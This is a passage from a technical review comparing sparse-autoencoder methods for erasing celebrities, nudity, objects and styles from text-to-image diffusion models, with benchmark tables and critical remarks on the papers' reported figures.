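Bill Clinton is one of the targets, and Bill Murray and Bill Nye are on the retain list. A feature that responds to "Bill" would also be in the sets for Murray and Nye, so the method excludes it and keeps only features more particular to Clinton. A long retain list could leave a target with no features. To reduce that risk, Tian and colleagues use a dictionary of 524,288 features, 683 times the length of the input vector.

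Adding another target needs no training. They compute its set in the same way and merge it with the others:

$$F_{erase} = \bigcup_{C} \hat F_C$$

The running time stays the same however many sets they merge. If the new target is already on the retain list, they would first have to take it off and recompute. The SAE must also have suitable features for the new name. All the celebrities in the experiments were among the 200 names in its training data, so the results don't show how well the method works on other names. Cywiński and Deja's removal rate of 51% for unseen styles is a reason not to assume it would work as well.

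### The SAE as a gate on prompts

SAeUron adds the reconstruction error back after an edit, but Tian and colleagues don't. Every prompt that passes through their SAE would therefore change a little, even if none of its features were on the list. To avoid this, they decide for each prompt whether to use the SAE's output.

The SAE encodes the text vector $e$, multiplies every feature in $F_{erase}$ by a negative number such as −2, and decodes the result to $\hat e$. In an ordinary prompt these features are inactive, so $\hat e$ differs from $e$ only by the usual reconstruction error. When a prompt names a target, the reversed features make the difference much larger. Tian and colleagues therefore set a threshold on $\|e - \hat e\|^2$ and pass $\hat e$ to the rest of the encoder only when the difference exceeds it. Otherwise, the encoder uses the original $e$.

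(The paper's formula assigns 1 to errors below the threshold, which one could read as "target present". The method makes sense only if a small error means that the target is absent.)

They call this a zero-shot classifier because it isn't trained to recognise targets. It depends on the large dictionary because, with fewer features, each one is active on more tokens, and the errors for targets and ordinary prompts overlap more. Kim and Ghadiyaram, who only want to subtract a concept, saw no improvement from a larger dictionary.

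Tian and colleagues erased 50 celebrities at once. They used a celebrity detector to measure how often the targets and the 100 other celebrities were still recognisable. The last column shows the FID on 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by real users. CPE trains a separate gated module for each concept and inserts it into the cross-attention layers.

| Method | Targets recognised | Others recognised | FID on users' prompts |
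|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret-then-Deactivate | 0.00% | 89.12% | 0.91 |
| CPE | 0.37% | 88.26% | 4.18 |
| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% | 11.10 |
| ESD-x | 7.30% | 10.39% | 9.46 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.00% | 2.84% | 63.61 |
| CA | 90.16% | 87.04% | 8.55 |

The unmodified model also scores 89.12% on the other celebrities. The scores match because the gate returned the original vectors for those prompts, so the model generated the same images. Erasing 100 artists lowered the CLIPScore for those artists from 29.72 to 19.88, slightly below CPE's 20.67, and did not affect the remaining artists.

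Retention on the 100 other celebrities is an easy test, because they were in the SAE's training data and on the retain list. The users' prompts are a fairer test, and the method has a large lead on them. With a factor below −2, the gate classified over 95% of these prompts as ordinary. Some of the rest may be correct detections, because people who write such prompts often name artists. For example, one of Kim and Ghadiyaram's demonstration prompts names Christopher Balaskas, who is on Tian and colleagues' list of artists to erase.

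But the evaluation lacks a much simpler baseline, a plain text search for the 50 names. Every celebrity prompt contains the person's full name in one of five fixed templates, such as "A portrait of" followed by the name. The search would find all of these prompts without error, and deleting the name would leave the rest of the prompt intact. The gate is worth having if it also catches misspellings, descriptions and indirect references, but the celebrity test contains none of these.

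### A target and a harmless concept in one prompt

One of Tian and colleagues' test prompts is "An oil painting of Adam Driver", where the edit should remove the actor and keep the oil painting style. Suppose that an SAE has one feature for Adam Driver, one for oil paintings and one for actors in general. The example below compares this prompt with "An oil painting of Aaron Paul", which names an actor on the retain list. The activations are invented, and each feature direction has length 1. The three edits are applied to the vector for the last token of the name, with strengths from the papers.

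| Prompt and feature | Original | Concept Steerers, $\lambda=-0.5$ | Single feature, $\lambda=0.8$ | Interpret-then-Deactivate, factor −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver: "Adam Driver" | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −6.0 |
| Driver: "actor" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Driver: "oil painting" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paul: "Adam Driver" | 0 | −1.5 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Paul: "Aaron Paul" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
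| Paul: "actor" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Paul: "oil painting" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Concept Steerers halves every feature that "Adam Driver" activates, including the actor feature, and does the same to the prompt about Aaron Paul. The method from He et al. doesn't change the actor feature, but it still moves Aaron Paul's vector away from Adam Driver's.

Interpret-then-Deactivate excludes the actor feature because it is also active for Aaron Paul. The edit moves the Driver feature from 3.0 to −6.0, and this change of 9 adds 81 to the squared error. If the ordinary reconstruction error is 4, the total is 85 for the Driver prompt and 4 for the other prompt. With a threshold of 20, the gate edits only the Driver prompt.

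The generated images are consistent with this. When the SAE is applied to any of layers 6 to 10, the model still produces an oil painting of a person, but the person is no longer Adam Driver.

A prompt for both men in one photograph would be harder. If the gate applies to the whole prompt, the target's name triggers it, and Aaron Paul's vectors also pass through the SAE and lose whatever it can't reconstruct. The later blocks of the encoder could also carry some of the edit from one name to the other. The experiments don't test this case, because each celebrity prompt names only one person.

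### Comparing the nudity results

All three groups test nudity on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4, but their numbers don't fit on one scale.

| | What NudeNet measures | Unmodified | After erasure | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ghadiyaram | Images with nudity | 17.8% | 0.36% | TraSCE, 0.45% |
| He and colleagues, one feature | Body parts detected | 646 | 25 | DuMo, 34 |
| Tian and colleagues | Body parts detected | 743 | 18 | AdvUnlearn, 28 |

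He and colleagues also report nudity in 1.50% of images, four times the rate for Concept Steerers. The two rates are not directly comparable, even though the unmodified model scores 17.8% in both papers. He and colleagues use only the 931 I2P prompts labeled "sexual", and RECE scores 6.34% in their table but 0.72% in Kim and Ghadiyaram's. CA's results vary even more, from 95 detections in He and colleagues' test to 838 in Tian and colleagues', which is more than the unmodified model produces.

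Interpret-then-Deactivate has 18 detections in total, the same as SAeUron, but ten of them are male genitalia, compared with seven for the unmodified model. Some may be false alarms, but there is no sign that the method removes this category. Tian and colleagues selected their features using four words, "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", whereas the other two groups explicitly named male body parts.

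The gate is also less precise for nudity than for celebrities. The CLIPScore on everyday captions stays at 31.02 with 50 celebrities erased but falls to 30.42 with nudity erased, so the gate must be editing some harmless captions. Unlike a celebrity's name, which is either in a prompt or not, nudity is related in varying degrees to words about bodies, beds and bathrooms.

All three groups report strong results against adversarial prompts as well.

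### What an edited prompt can't control

A prompt's vectors have no positions in the image, so an edit to them applies wherever the denoiser uses them. SAeUron, by contrast, can suppress a feature on the horse's head and leave the field alone. A museum editing the text couldn't choose a region in order to allow nude statues but block nude visitors. The feature used by He and colleagues is also unlikely to separate the two by meaning, because their concept prompts for nudity include "Statue of a naked human form in a museum". As future work, Kim and Ghadiyaram suggest letting users select an area of the image, which would require an edit inside the denoiser.

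The denoiser also contains learned associations of its own. I2P prompts often produce nudity without explicitly mentioning it, so a gated text-side method has to detect some sign of it in the wording. The low counts on I2P suggest that there usually is one. When there isn't, the gate leaves the prompt unchanged. The two methods that subtract from every prompt don't depend on detecting a sign, but they also alter harmless prompts.

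Some content never passes through the text encoder. Many image services let a user upload a picture and ask for changes. The denoiser then starts from a noisy version of the upload, and the prompt may be only "sharper, with warmer light". If the upload shows a celebrity on the blocked list, a gate on the text has nothing to detect. The three papers test only images that begin with a prompt and pure noise. SAeUron might detect the celebrity because it uses activations from the half-finished picture.

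## September 2025 to May 2026: training one feature per concept

SAeUron works least well on objects. Each object needs its own tuning, and removing one often damages others. From September 2025, researchers tried to do better by training the SAE with labels that name what each picture shows. Labels make objects easier to remove, sometimes with a single feature. But using them gives up one attraction of SAEs, which was that nobody had to choose the concepts before training.

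### Split features and shared features

An SAE trained without labels often spreads one concept over many features, which researchers call feature splitting. One feature can also represent several concepts. For example, SAeUron's feature 17704 is active on the heads of both cats and dogs.

Both make sense because the SAE has to reconstruct each image position separately, using few active features. A horse's hoof looks nothing like its ear, so two specific features reconstruct those positions better than one general horse feature would. Cat and dog heads look alike, so a shared feature describes them with fewer active features. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* offers the same explanation for sharing. This is a problem for concept removal because people ask to remove whole concepts, such as horses, while the SAE's features represent parts, such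 as hooves and ears.

When a concept is split across several features, the person removing it has to search for how many to suppress and how strongly. The side effects on other animals occur because concepts share features.

### How SAEmnesia binds a concept to a feature

*SAEmnesia*, by Enrico Cassano, Riccardo Renzulli and colleagues, mostly in Turin, first appeared in September 2025 and then at ICML 2026. It keeps most of SAeUron and adds a second round of training:

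1. The group start with an ordinary SAE of 20,480 features on block up.1.1, trained without labels.
2. They compute SAeUron's importance score for each of the 20 objects and 50 styles in UnlearnCanvas, and assign each concept to its highest-scoring feature.
3. They continue training with an extra loss that makes the assigned feature active when its concept is present.
4. To erase the concept, they apply SAeUron's edit to that one feature.

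Labeling takes almost no work because each training image comes from a prompt about one object in one style, and every activation vector gets its object and style labels from that prompt.

For a batch of $B$ vectors, where $T_b$ is the set of concepts labelled on vector $b$, the extra loss is

$$L_{CA} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{|T_b|}\sum_{c\in T_b} -\log\sigma\big(v^{(b)}_{i_c}\big)$$

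Here $i_c$ is the feature assigned to concept $c$, $v$ is the encoder's output before TopK, and $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. For a vector from a dog picture, the loss is 3.05 if the dog feature's output is −3, 0.69 if it is 0, and 0.05 if it is 3, so training raises the output until the feature is clearly active.

The full loss adds this to the usual one:

$$L = L_{SAE} + \beta\,(L_{CA} + \eta L_{DC}) + \lambda L_1$$

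$L_{SAE}$ is the reconstruction loss with its term for dead features, and $L_1$ penalises large activations. $L_{DC}$ is the average correlation between the object features and the style features, so lowering it makes a "dog" feature less likely to correlate with a style. The Turin group set $\beta = 3$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. With $\beta = 10$, the model produced blank white images.

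A good deal of the unsupervised SAE survives. The reconstruction loss still covers every vector, and the other 20,410 features have no label.

Labelling styles helps preserve them even when the target is an object. When the group labelled only objects, the classifier still recognised the style in 75.09% of pictures after an erasure. Adding style labels raised this to 86.46%, and adding $L_{DC}$ raised it to 88.60%. It is therefore useful to label the concepts that should be kept, as well as those to be erased, when training such an SAE.

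The loss has three gaps. First, the label applies to the whole picture, so the dog feature also has to become active on the sofa behind the dog. Second, $L_{CA}$ only raises a feature's activation, so it never lowers the dog feature's activation on pictures of cats. Third, each concept is assigned its highest-scoring feature, even if another concept already has the same one.

The results for cats and dogs show the last two gaps. In SAeUron's SAE, cats and dogs have the same top feature at 10 denoising steps. The number is still 10 in the version of SAEmnesia that the group use for their main results, but only 3 in a version trained with labels from the start, which scores almost as well overall. The group acknowledge that similar concepts still interfere, and suggest a stronger decorrelation penalty for pairs that CLIP rates as close.

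### What SAEmnesia gains

Training concentrates each concept in one feature. For flowers, the best feature has an importance score of 0.0166 in SAeUron's SAE and 0.0404 in SAEmnesia's. In a nearest-neighbour test like Cywiński and Deja's, the top feature alone identified objects nearly as well as the whole dictionary for most of the denoising steps.

With one feature per concept, only the strength has to be tuned. The Turin group count 210 evaluations per concept for SAeUron (7 strengths times 30 possible numbers of features) and 7 for SAEmnesia, which gives the 96.67% cut. This assumes that someone tries every number of features from 1 to 30. The grid that Cywiński and Deja published for cats, dogs and towers has only eight numbers of features, or 56 combinations, which makes the cut 87.5%. SAEmnesia also takes more work to train, because each step takes 385 milliseconds instead of 71 and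 the group tried 27 combinations of loss weights. They only had to do this once, though, and the reduction in tuning applies to every concept.

The gain in removing objects depends on which SAeUron scores one uses:

| Method, objects only | UA | IRA | CRA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.5 |
| SAeUron, as the Turin group ran it | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.3 |
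| SAeUron, as published at ICML | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 90.0 |
| SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 94.3 |

The stated improvement of 9.22% is the difference in percentage points between the first two means. Compared with SAeUron's published scores, SAEmnesia gains 1.6 points on average. It removes targets far more often but does more damage to everything else. An outside group's run of SAeUron came close to the published scores, so the smaller gain is probably the fairer estimate. For styles, which were already easy, the two methods are practically equal.

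(An appendix gives the same version of SAEmnesia 91.75, 93.16 and 88.60, with the same stated mean of 91.51. Those three numbers average 91.17.)

SAEmnesia also uses much smaller factors, averaging −6.6 for objects compared with −21.25 for SAeUron. But a smaller factor can move the vector just as far, because the edit rule multiplies the factor by the feature's average activation, and training with labels raises that activation. For the sample images in its main text, SAEmnesia uses a factor of −1 and edits only the last 25 steps to reduce artifacts, so those images don't show the results of the settings used for the scores.

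The group also removed nine objects one after another, a test that Cywiński and Deja had run only with styles. After all nine removals, SAEmnesia removed the targets in 92.4% of pictures and SAeUron in 64%. The reported improvement of 28.4% is the difference between these figures, again in percentage points. But retention, the average of IRA and CRA, had fallen to 60.9% for SAEmnesia and 48.4% for SAeUron. A service that blocked nine objects this way would damage a large share of its harmless pictures.

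Nudity doesn't fit into one feature. Suppressing the top feature leaves 47 NudeNet detections on I2P, more than SAeUron's 18. Suppressing two leaves 9. The group explain that their training prompts for nudity covered two concepts, "naked man" and "naked woman", and that nudity was rare in the training data. Two features are still far easier to inspect than the 205 that SAeUron needs, according to the same paper. But the factor for the pair is −600, compared with −49 for the single feature. (The paper lists identical CLIPScores and FIDs for these two very different edits, so one row may be a copy of the other.)

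SAEmnesia also holds up better than SAeUron when attackers optimise prompts to bring an object back.

### Guided SAEs, from language models

Language model researchers had the same idea slightly earlier. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* that ordinary SAEs do not fully isolate concepts. Their guided SAE conditions its features on labelled concepts during training, so that a known feature represents each concept. They tested it on detecting toxic text, identifying writing styles and recognising private attributes, and reported finer steering with less loss of text quality.

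They also proposed a score for how well one feature captures a concept, based on how accurately the best single feature detects it. The code that Härle and colleagues published scales this accuracy by multiple terms, one of which falls when adding more features would improve detection. A concept split across features therefore scores poorly even if its best feature is quite accurate.

Cassano and colleagues brought guided SAEs to image generators in *Look But Don't Touch*, a later paper that shares several authors with SAEmnesia. They believe that nobody had used guided SAEs for concept erasure in these models before. Their edit moves the activation vector $x$ by a fixed amount along the concept's feature direction $\mathbf{d}_c$:

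$$x' = x + \gamma_c\,\mathbf{d}_c \qquad \text{where the feature is above its average}$$

The factor $\gamma_c$ is negative, so the printed formula, which subtracts the resulting negative amount, would add the concept. This edit has the same size at every position where the feature exceeds the threshold, whereas SAeUron's edit grows with the feature's activation.

The guided SAE scores 78.14 for UA, 96.14 for IRA and 95.56 for CRA on objects. These scores are nearly identical to SAeUron's published results, so the labels seem to have made the search for features unnecessary without improving the removal. The suppression step is probably the limit, because the same SAE reaches an average of 95.33% when Cassano and colleagues use it only to locate the object and then replace the patches it occupies.

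### Separating concepts without assigning features

*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (May 2026) presents SAEParate, a method by Hyeonjin Kim, Hangyeol Jung and colleagues at Yonsei University and KAIST in South Korea. They let a concept use several features, and train the SAE so that different concepts produce different activation patterns across the whole dictionary.

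For each picture $i$ at one denoising step, they first combine the encoder outputs $z_{i,p}$ from all positions $p$ into one long vector:

$$r_i = \sum_p \alpha_{i,p}\,z_{i,p}$$

The weights $\alpha_{i,p}$ come from the denoiser's own cross-attention and add up to 1. They are large where the image reads from the word "dog" and small on the sofa, which addresses the first gap in SAEmnesia's loss. The group scale $r_i$ to length 1, giving $u_i$, and add a contrastive loss:

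$$L_{LSC} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

$P(i)$ contains the other samples with the same label in the batch of $N$, always including one of the same concept at a neighbouring denoising step. The constant $\tau$ is 0.07. The loss is low when a dog picture's vector is closer to those of other dog pictures than to any others in the batch.

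Suppose the batch contains one other dog picture and one cat picture. If the first dog has a similarity of 0.9 with the other dog and 0.7 with the cat, its loss is 0.06. Swapping the two similarities raises the loss to 2.91. Training can lower the loss by making the dogs more alike or by moving the cat away, but $L_{CA}$ in SAEmnesia has no equivalent of moving the cat away.

The group also give the encoder an extra layer with a nonlinear function, because one matrix wasn't flexible enough to pull similar concepts apart. The decoder stays linear, so each feature still has a single direction. They tested the parts separately on SAEs trained with an eighth of the prompts:

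| Version | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 58.14 | 96.74 | 97.45 |
| Extra encoder layer only | 47.55 | 96.69 | 97.53 |
| Contrastive loss only | 83.82 | 95.23 | 91.55 |
| Both, with equal weight on every position | 79.41 | 97.28 | 95.56 |
| Both, weighted by cross-attention | 95.59 | 96.48 | 93.46 |

Most of the improvement comes from the contrastive loss, and the extra layer helps only in combination with it. Weighting all positions equally lowers removal by 16 points, which suggests that labelling the background as "dog" is harmful.

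With all the training data, SAEParate scores 95.20 for UA, 95.91 for IRA and 94.26 for CRA on objects. These scores average 95.1, slightly above SalUn's 94.3, though SalUn preserves both other objects and styles better. Across all six object and style scores, SAEParate averages 97.09, compared with 94.85 for SAEmnesia and 94.03 for SAeUron.

SAEParate uses between one and four features per object, so the Yonsei group still search for two settings for each object: the number of features and the factor that multiplies them. But the factors are small. Nine of the 20 objects use −0.1, and only flames and jellyfish need a factor below −1. Unless the features are extremely active, multiplying them by −0.1 is close to setting them to zero, which removed almost nothing in SAeUron.

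Separation makes reconstruction less accurate. With equal training, the unexplained share of variance rose from 17.2% to 21.7%. CLIPScore stayed about the same, probably because the method adds the reconstruction error back after the edit, as SAeUron does.

SAEParate also works better than SAeUron when concepts are removed one after another. The group removed architecture, bears, birds, butterflies and cats, in that order. After the fifth removal, SAeUron's retention was 4.96%. It had ruined nearly every picture, so its removal rates of 98% to 100% mean very little. SAEParate's retention was 87.67%, and its removal rate averaged 83%, with a low of 67% for butterflies.

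### Removing one combination

In the most demanding test in UnlearnCanvas, an eraser must remove one object in one style, such as dogs in the Cartoon style, while preserving both dogs in other styles and other objects in the Cartoon style. The table gives averages over the benchmark's combinations.

| Method | Combination removed | Same style, other objects kept | Same object, other styles kept | Unrelated pictures kept |
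|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEParate | 94.11 | 93.49 | 91.66 | 98.82 |
| SalUn | 42.21 | 62.45 | 70.93 | 87.28 |
| SAeUron | 63.00 | 16.98 | 75.84 | 71.90 |
| SAEmnesia, adapted | 81.00 | 59.58 | 11.18 | 54.60 |

SAEmnesia wasn't designed to remove combinations of object and style, so the Yonsei group adapted it by giving every combination its own feature. Removing one combination then also removed almost all pictures of the same object in other styles, as one would expect from a loss that raises the "cartoon dog" feature on cartoon dogs but never lowers it on watercolour ones. SAEParate's loss does lower the feature on other combinations, with extra weight on pictures that share only the object or only the style with the target.

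SAEParate leads by a very wide margin, but the group trained a separate SAE for this test, for 69 hours on an NVIDIA B200, a much faster card than the one Cywiński and Deja used. The training loss took the list of target combinations as an input, and at least a fifth of every batch showed one of them. SalUn and SAeUron had no such preparation. The result shows that SAE features can separate a cartoon dog from other dogs when the SAE is trained with that combination as a target.

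A smaller experiment used real dog breeds. The group labelled golden retrievers "forget" and gave 13 other breeds a single "retain" label, so nobody had to label each breed separately. SAEParate removed all the golden retrievers and kept 77.2% of the other dogs, while SAeUron removed 75.0% and kept 33.1%. TRUST, a recent fine-tuning method, also removed all the golden retrievers and kept 68.8% of the other dogs. Using two labels reduces the labelling work, but this SAE is trained to remove only one breed. Training a new SAE for every request would give up SAEs' main advantage over fine-tuning.

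Separating male from female nudity was harder. When used to remove naked women, SAEParate reduced detections of female breasts and genitals from 340 to 89, and male detections stayed at 14. SAeUron left 253 female detections in the same test.

Both methods lose selectivity on other models. On SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia removes 63.63% of objects but keeps only 45.15% of the others, while an SAE from Surkov and colleagues removes 13.92% and keeps 85.55%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, whose denoiser is a transformer, SAEParate raises removal from an ordinary SAE's 43.3% to 71.7%, but retention falls from 70.8% to 60.3%. Both groups call these results preliminary because the UnlearnCanvas classifiers were trained on another model's images. The results are still a reason for caution, since the clean separation so far comes from a model fine-tuned on tidy, single-object images.

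### Concepts without a label

Both groups repeated Cywiński and Deja's test on unseen styles, in which the SAE is trained on 25 styles and then used to remove the other 25. For each new concept, they select features by importance score, as SAeUron does.

SAEmnesia removed 53.07% of the unfamiliar styles, compared with 50.69% for SAeUron in the same test. This gain of about two points is weak evidence for the Turin group's conclusion that the benefit of labels transfers to new concepts, and SAEmnesia still fails nearly half the time. SAEParate removed 72.60%, but it retained other styles about as poorly as SAeUron (68.49% compared with 67.38%).

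The Yonsei group also claim a large gain in preserving objects across all 50 styles, with a CRA of 97.40% compared with 80.74% for SAeUron. The SAeUron figure comes from the inconsistent table in its preprint. When familiar and unfamiliar styles are measured separately, the two methods score within about two points of each other.

So training with labels doesn't seem to make unfamiliar concepts harder to remove, and the contrastive loss may even help. This weakens the objection that supervision gives up an open-ended dictionary, since SAeUron's dictionary was never very open-ended. Labelling concepts before training is an easy choice for an image service with a fixed list of banned concepts.

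The case for training one feature per concept is weaker when removal requests keep arriving. If an artist complains after training, the service must either accept a removal rate of somewhere between 50% and 75% or do another long training run, whereas SalUn takes 11 minutes for a new concept. The Turin group also doubt that one feature per concept would scale from their 70 concepts to 20,000 or more. Labels would be harder to get, because ordinary captions leave things out. A caption such as "a family at the beach" doesn't mention the dog in the background, so the SAE would treat that picture as an example without dogs.

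Neither group reports removing a concept that was in the training images but had no label, which would be the best test of how much relying on labels limits these methods. The 25 unfamiliar styles were also missing from the training images, so the results for those styles can't separate the effect of missing labels from the effect of missing images.

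## June 2026: features that detect a concept but damage the image when suppressed

The main scores for SAeUron and SAEmnesia come from classifiers, which check whether an object is recognisable but don't penalise poor image quality. In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues, who include SAEmnesia's two first authors, examined image quality and found visible damage in about half of the images that the two erasers produce. They explain the damage by arguing that SAE features locate an object well, but that pushing a feature far below zero creates out-of-distribution activations, unlike any the model produces by itself. They therefore use the SAE only to find the object, and remove it by copying other parts of the picture over it.

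### How far suppression pushes the activations

Suppose an activation vector has a length of 100, and a dog feature contributes a component of length 30 at right angles to the rest. Setting the feature to zero shortens the vector to 95.4. Multiplying the feature by −15 changes its contribution from 30 to −450 and lengthens the vector to 460. The new vector is far too long and contains a large negative amount of a feature whose activation is normally zero or positive. The later layers of the denoiser never received such a vector in training.

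Cassano and colleagues compared activations with and without suppression for four SAEs: those from SAeUron and SAEmnesia, a guided SAE of the type Härle and colleagues designed for language models, and the SAE Surkov and colleagues trained for SDXL Turbo. The original vectors have lengths of around 100, while the lengths of the suppressed vectors have a long tail that reaches 1,000. The first column of figures below shows the share of individual activation values outside the model's normal distribution, and the second shows the share of vectors with an abnormal length.

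| SAE | Abnormal values | Abnormal lengths | Images with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| Guided SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

(The paper's text also says that half of SDXL Turbo's activations are abnormal, directly after giving the figure of 83.7%.)

The lengths were measured at the median of the factors each method searches through, which is −15 for both SAeUron and SAEmnesia. In normal use, SAeUron's factors for objects average −21.25, while *SAEmnesia* lists factors weaker than −15 for 18 of its 20 objects. The table therefore probably understates SAeUron's usual shift and overstates SAEmnesia's.

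Strong suppression clearly produces abnormal activations, but their number doesn't reliably predict how bad the image looks. Almost every vector from the guided SAE has an abnormal length, yet this SAE causes the fewest artifacts. SDXL Turbo has three times SAeUron's share of abnormal values and nearly the same artifact rate. Four SAEs on two models are too few to show that abnormal activations cause the artifacts.

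### How many pictures are damaged

To count damaged pictures, the group used Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that can answer questions about images. Its instructions were to label a picture as bad in any of three cases:

- A large blob or patch clearly breaks with the style around it.
- Most of the picture is a single flat colour.
- A faint, ghostly shape stands against a flat background.

The artifact rate is the share of images with this label. It is 2% for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% for SDXL Turbo, each measured on 1,020 images. The published percentages for single objects are consistent with 51 images per object.

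The share of pictures that SAeUron visibly damages varies greatly between objects, from 31.4% for humans to 74.5% for bears, 88.2% for cats and 98.0% for birds. In Cywiński and Deja's tests, the classifier still recognises birds in only 0.4% of pictures after removal, which is one of SAeUron's best scores. If those pictures resemble the ones Cassano and colleagues generated, nearly all of them are also visibly damaged.

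To check the automatic judge, Qwen2-VL, 18 people assessed a subset of 150 images. By majority vote, they found artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images and in none of the unmodified images. Qwen2-VL found them in 39.5% and 10.0%, respectively. The annotators agreed with each other fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The subset is small, since the two SAEmnesia percentages are consistent with 39 and 17 out of 43 images. It may also be unusual, because Qwen2-VL flags unmodified images five times as often in it as in the full set. But people and Qwen2-VL judged the same images, and people found more than twice as many damaged ones, so the table's 49.8% for SAEmnesia is probably too low.

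The Turin group already knew about the problem to some extent, so they used a gentler edit for the sample images in *SAEmnesia*.

### Copying other positions over the object

The alternative from Cassano and colleagues is called patch embedding replacement (PER). A patch embedding is the activation vector at one position of the image grid. At each denoising step, the method works as follows:

1. The SAE encodes the vector at every position. Positions where the target's features are active enough form a mask.
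2. The mask grows by one position in every direction, which the group call a padding of 1.
3. For each position in the mask, the method picks a random position outside it and copies that position's original vector over.
4. The grid goes on to the next block of the denoiser.

The method doesn't multiply any feature or use the SAE's decoder.

In this example, a dog feature is active at two positions in a five-by-five grid. The letters stand for the vectors outside the mask, and the padding includes diagonal neighbours.

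| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | padding | padding | padding | a | b |
| **Row 2** | padding | dog | padding | c | d |
| **Row 3** | padding | dog | padding | e | f |
| **Row 4** | padding | padding | padding | g | h |
| **Row 5** | i | j | k | l | m |

The mask covers 12 positions and leaves 13. One possible random draw gives this grid:

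| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | f | k | a | a | b |
| **Row 2** | h | c | m | c | d |
| **Row 3** | b | i | e | e | f |
| **Row 4** | l | d | j | g | h |
| **Row 5** | i | j | k | l | m |

The denoiser produced every vector in the new grid at this step, so none has an abnormal length. But the arrangement is new, so a piece of sky may now sit in the middle of a lawn. Cassano and colleagues found that the copied vectors' values are distributed much like those of the whole grid, with a far smaller shift than suppression causes.

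Padding is necessary because the layers of the denoiser mix neighbouring positions, so the positions around a dog also contain some information about it. The same mixing probably explains why random copying works better than a more obvious choice, which is to copy the nearest position outside the mask. In a test on SAEmnesia's SAE, random copying removed 77.84% of the objects and nearest-neighbour copying removed 59.51%. (The table for this test gives the padding as 1, but the figures for random copying are identical to those without padding elsewhere in the paper.)

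Early in generation, when the grid is mostly noise, the mask contains only a few scattered detected positions. These positions cluster around the object as the image becomes clearer.

### Scores before and after

The table gives object results on UnlearnCanvas, in percent. "Suppression" is each method's usual edit, and "replacement" uses the same SAE with a padding of 1. SDXL Turbo has no CRA value because nobody had fine-tuned it on the benchmark's styles.

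| SAE | Edit | UA | IRA | CRA | Mean | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Suppression | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron | Replacement | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 84.35 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | Suppression | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.51 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia | Replacement | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 93.75 | 15.5 |
| Guided SAE | Suppression | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 89.94 | 43.1 |
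| Guided SAE | Replacement | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 | 95.33 | 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | Suppression | 13.92 | 85.55 | – | 49.74 | 61.0 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | Replacement | 14.41 | 86.06 | – | 50.24 | 8.0 |

(The paper prints 93.45 as the mean for SAEmnesia with replacement, but the three scores average 93.75.)

Replacement greatly reduces artifacts for all four SAEs and preserves style much better for SAeUron and SAEmnesia. But removal is slightly weaker for those two, and SAeUron loses more than four points on other objects. A false detection may do more harm under replacement because the method overwrites the whole vector at that position, not only the part along one feature direction.

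The guided SAE improves most. Its mean of 95.33 is about a point above SalUn's 94.28 and close to the 95.1 that SAEParate reached by training its features differently. The mean varies by about 1.1 points between runs, so these three methods are practically tied on objects. Replacement needs no search for a multiplier, whereas the four suppression methods try six to nine values for every concept.

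Images of the objects that were meant to be kept also improve. Their FID falls from 50.56 to 34.88 with SAeUron's SAE, from 40.82 to 33.35 with SAEmnesia's, and from 39.38 to 36.19 with the guided SAE.

In a second study, 26 annotators compared 47 pairs of images from SAEmnesia, with one image in each pair made using replacement and the other using suppression. They preferred replacement in 885 of 1,183 judgments and suppression in 42. In 231 of the 256 ties, nearly a fifth of all judgments, they voted "both bad", so replacement still often fails to give a good picture.

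On SDXL Turbo, the SAE from Surkov and colleagues removes only about 14% of objects with either edit. *SAEmnesia* points out that the unedited model would score 0 on UA, 100 on IRA and 50 on average, so suppression scores slightly below the unedited model and replacement barely above it. Artifacts do drop from 61% to 8%, but it is easy to avoid artifacts when the object is left in the image.

Cassano and colleagues also propose a combined score, the Global Average, which includes the share of artifact-free images in the mean. It rises from 72.47 to 84.19 for SAeUron. The idea is sensible, but weak erasers score too high. Unmodified Stable Diffusion would get about 74, more than SAeUron's initial 72.47, and unmodified SDXL Turbo would get about 66, more than either edit on that model.

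### Dogs, people and nudity

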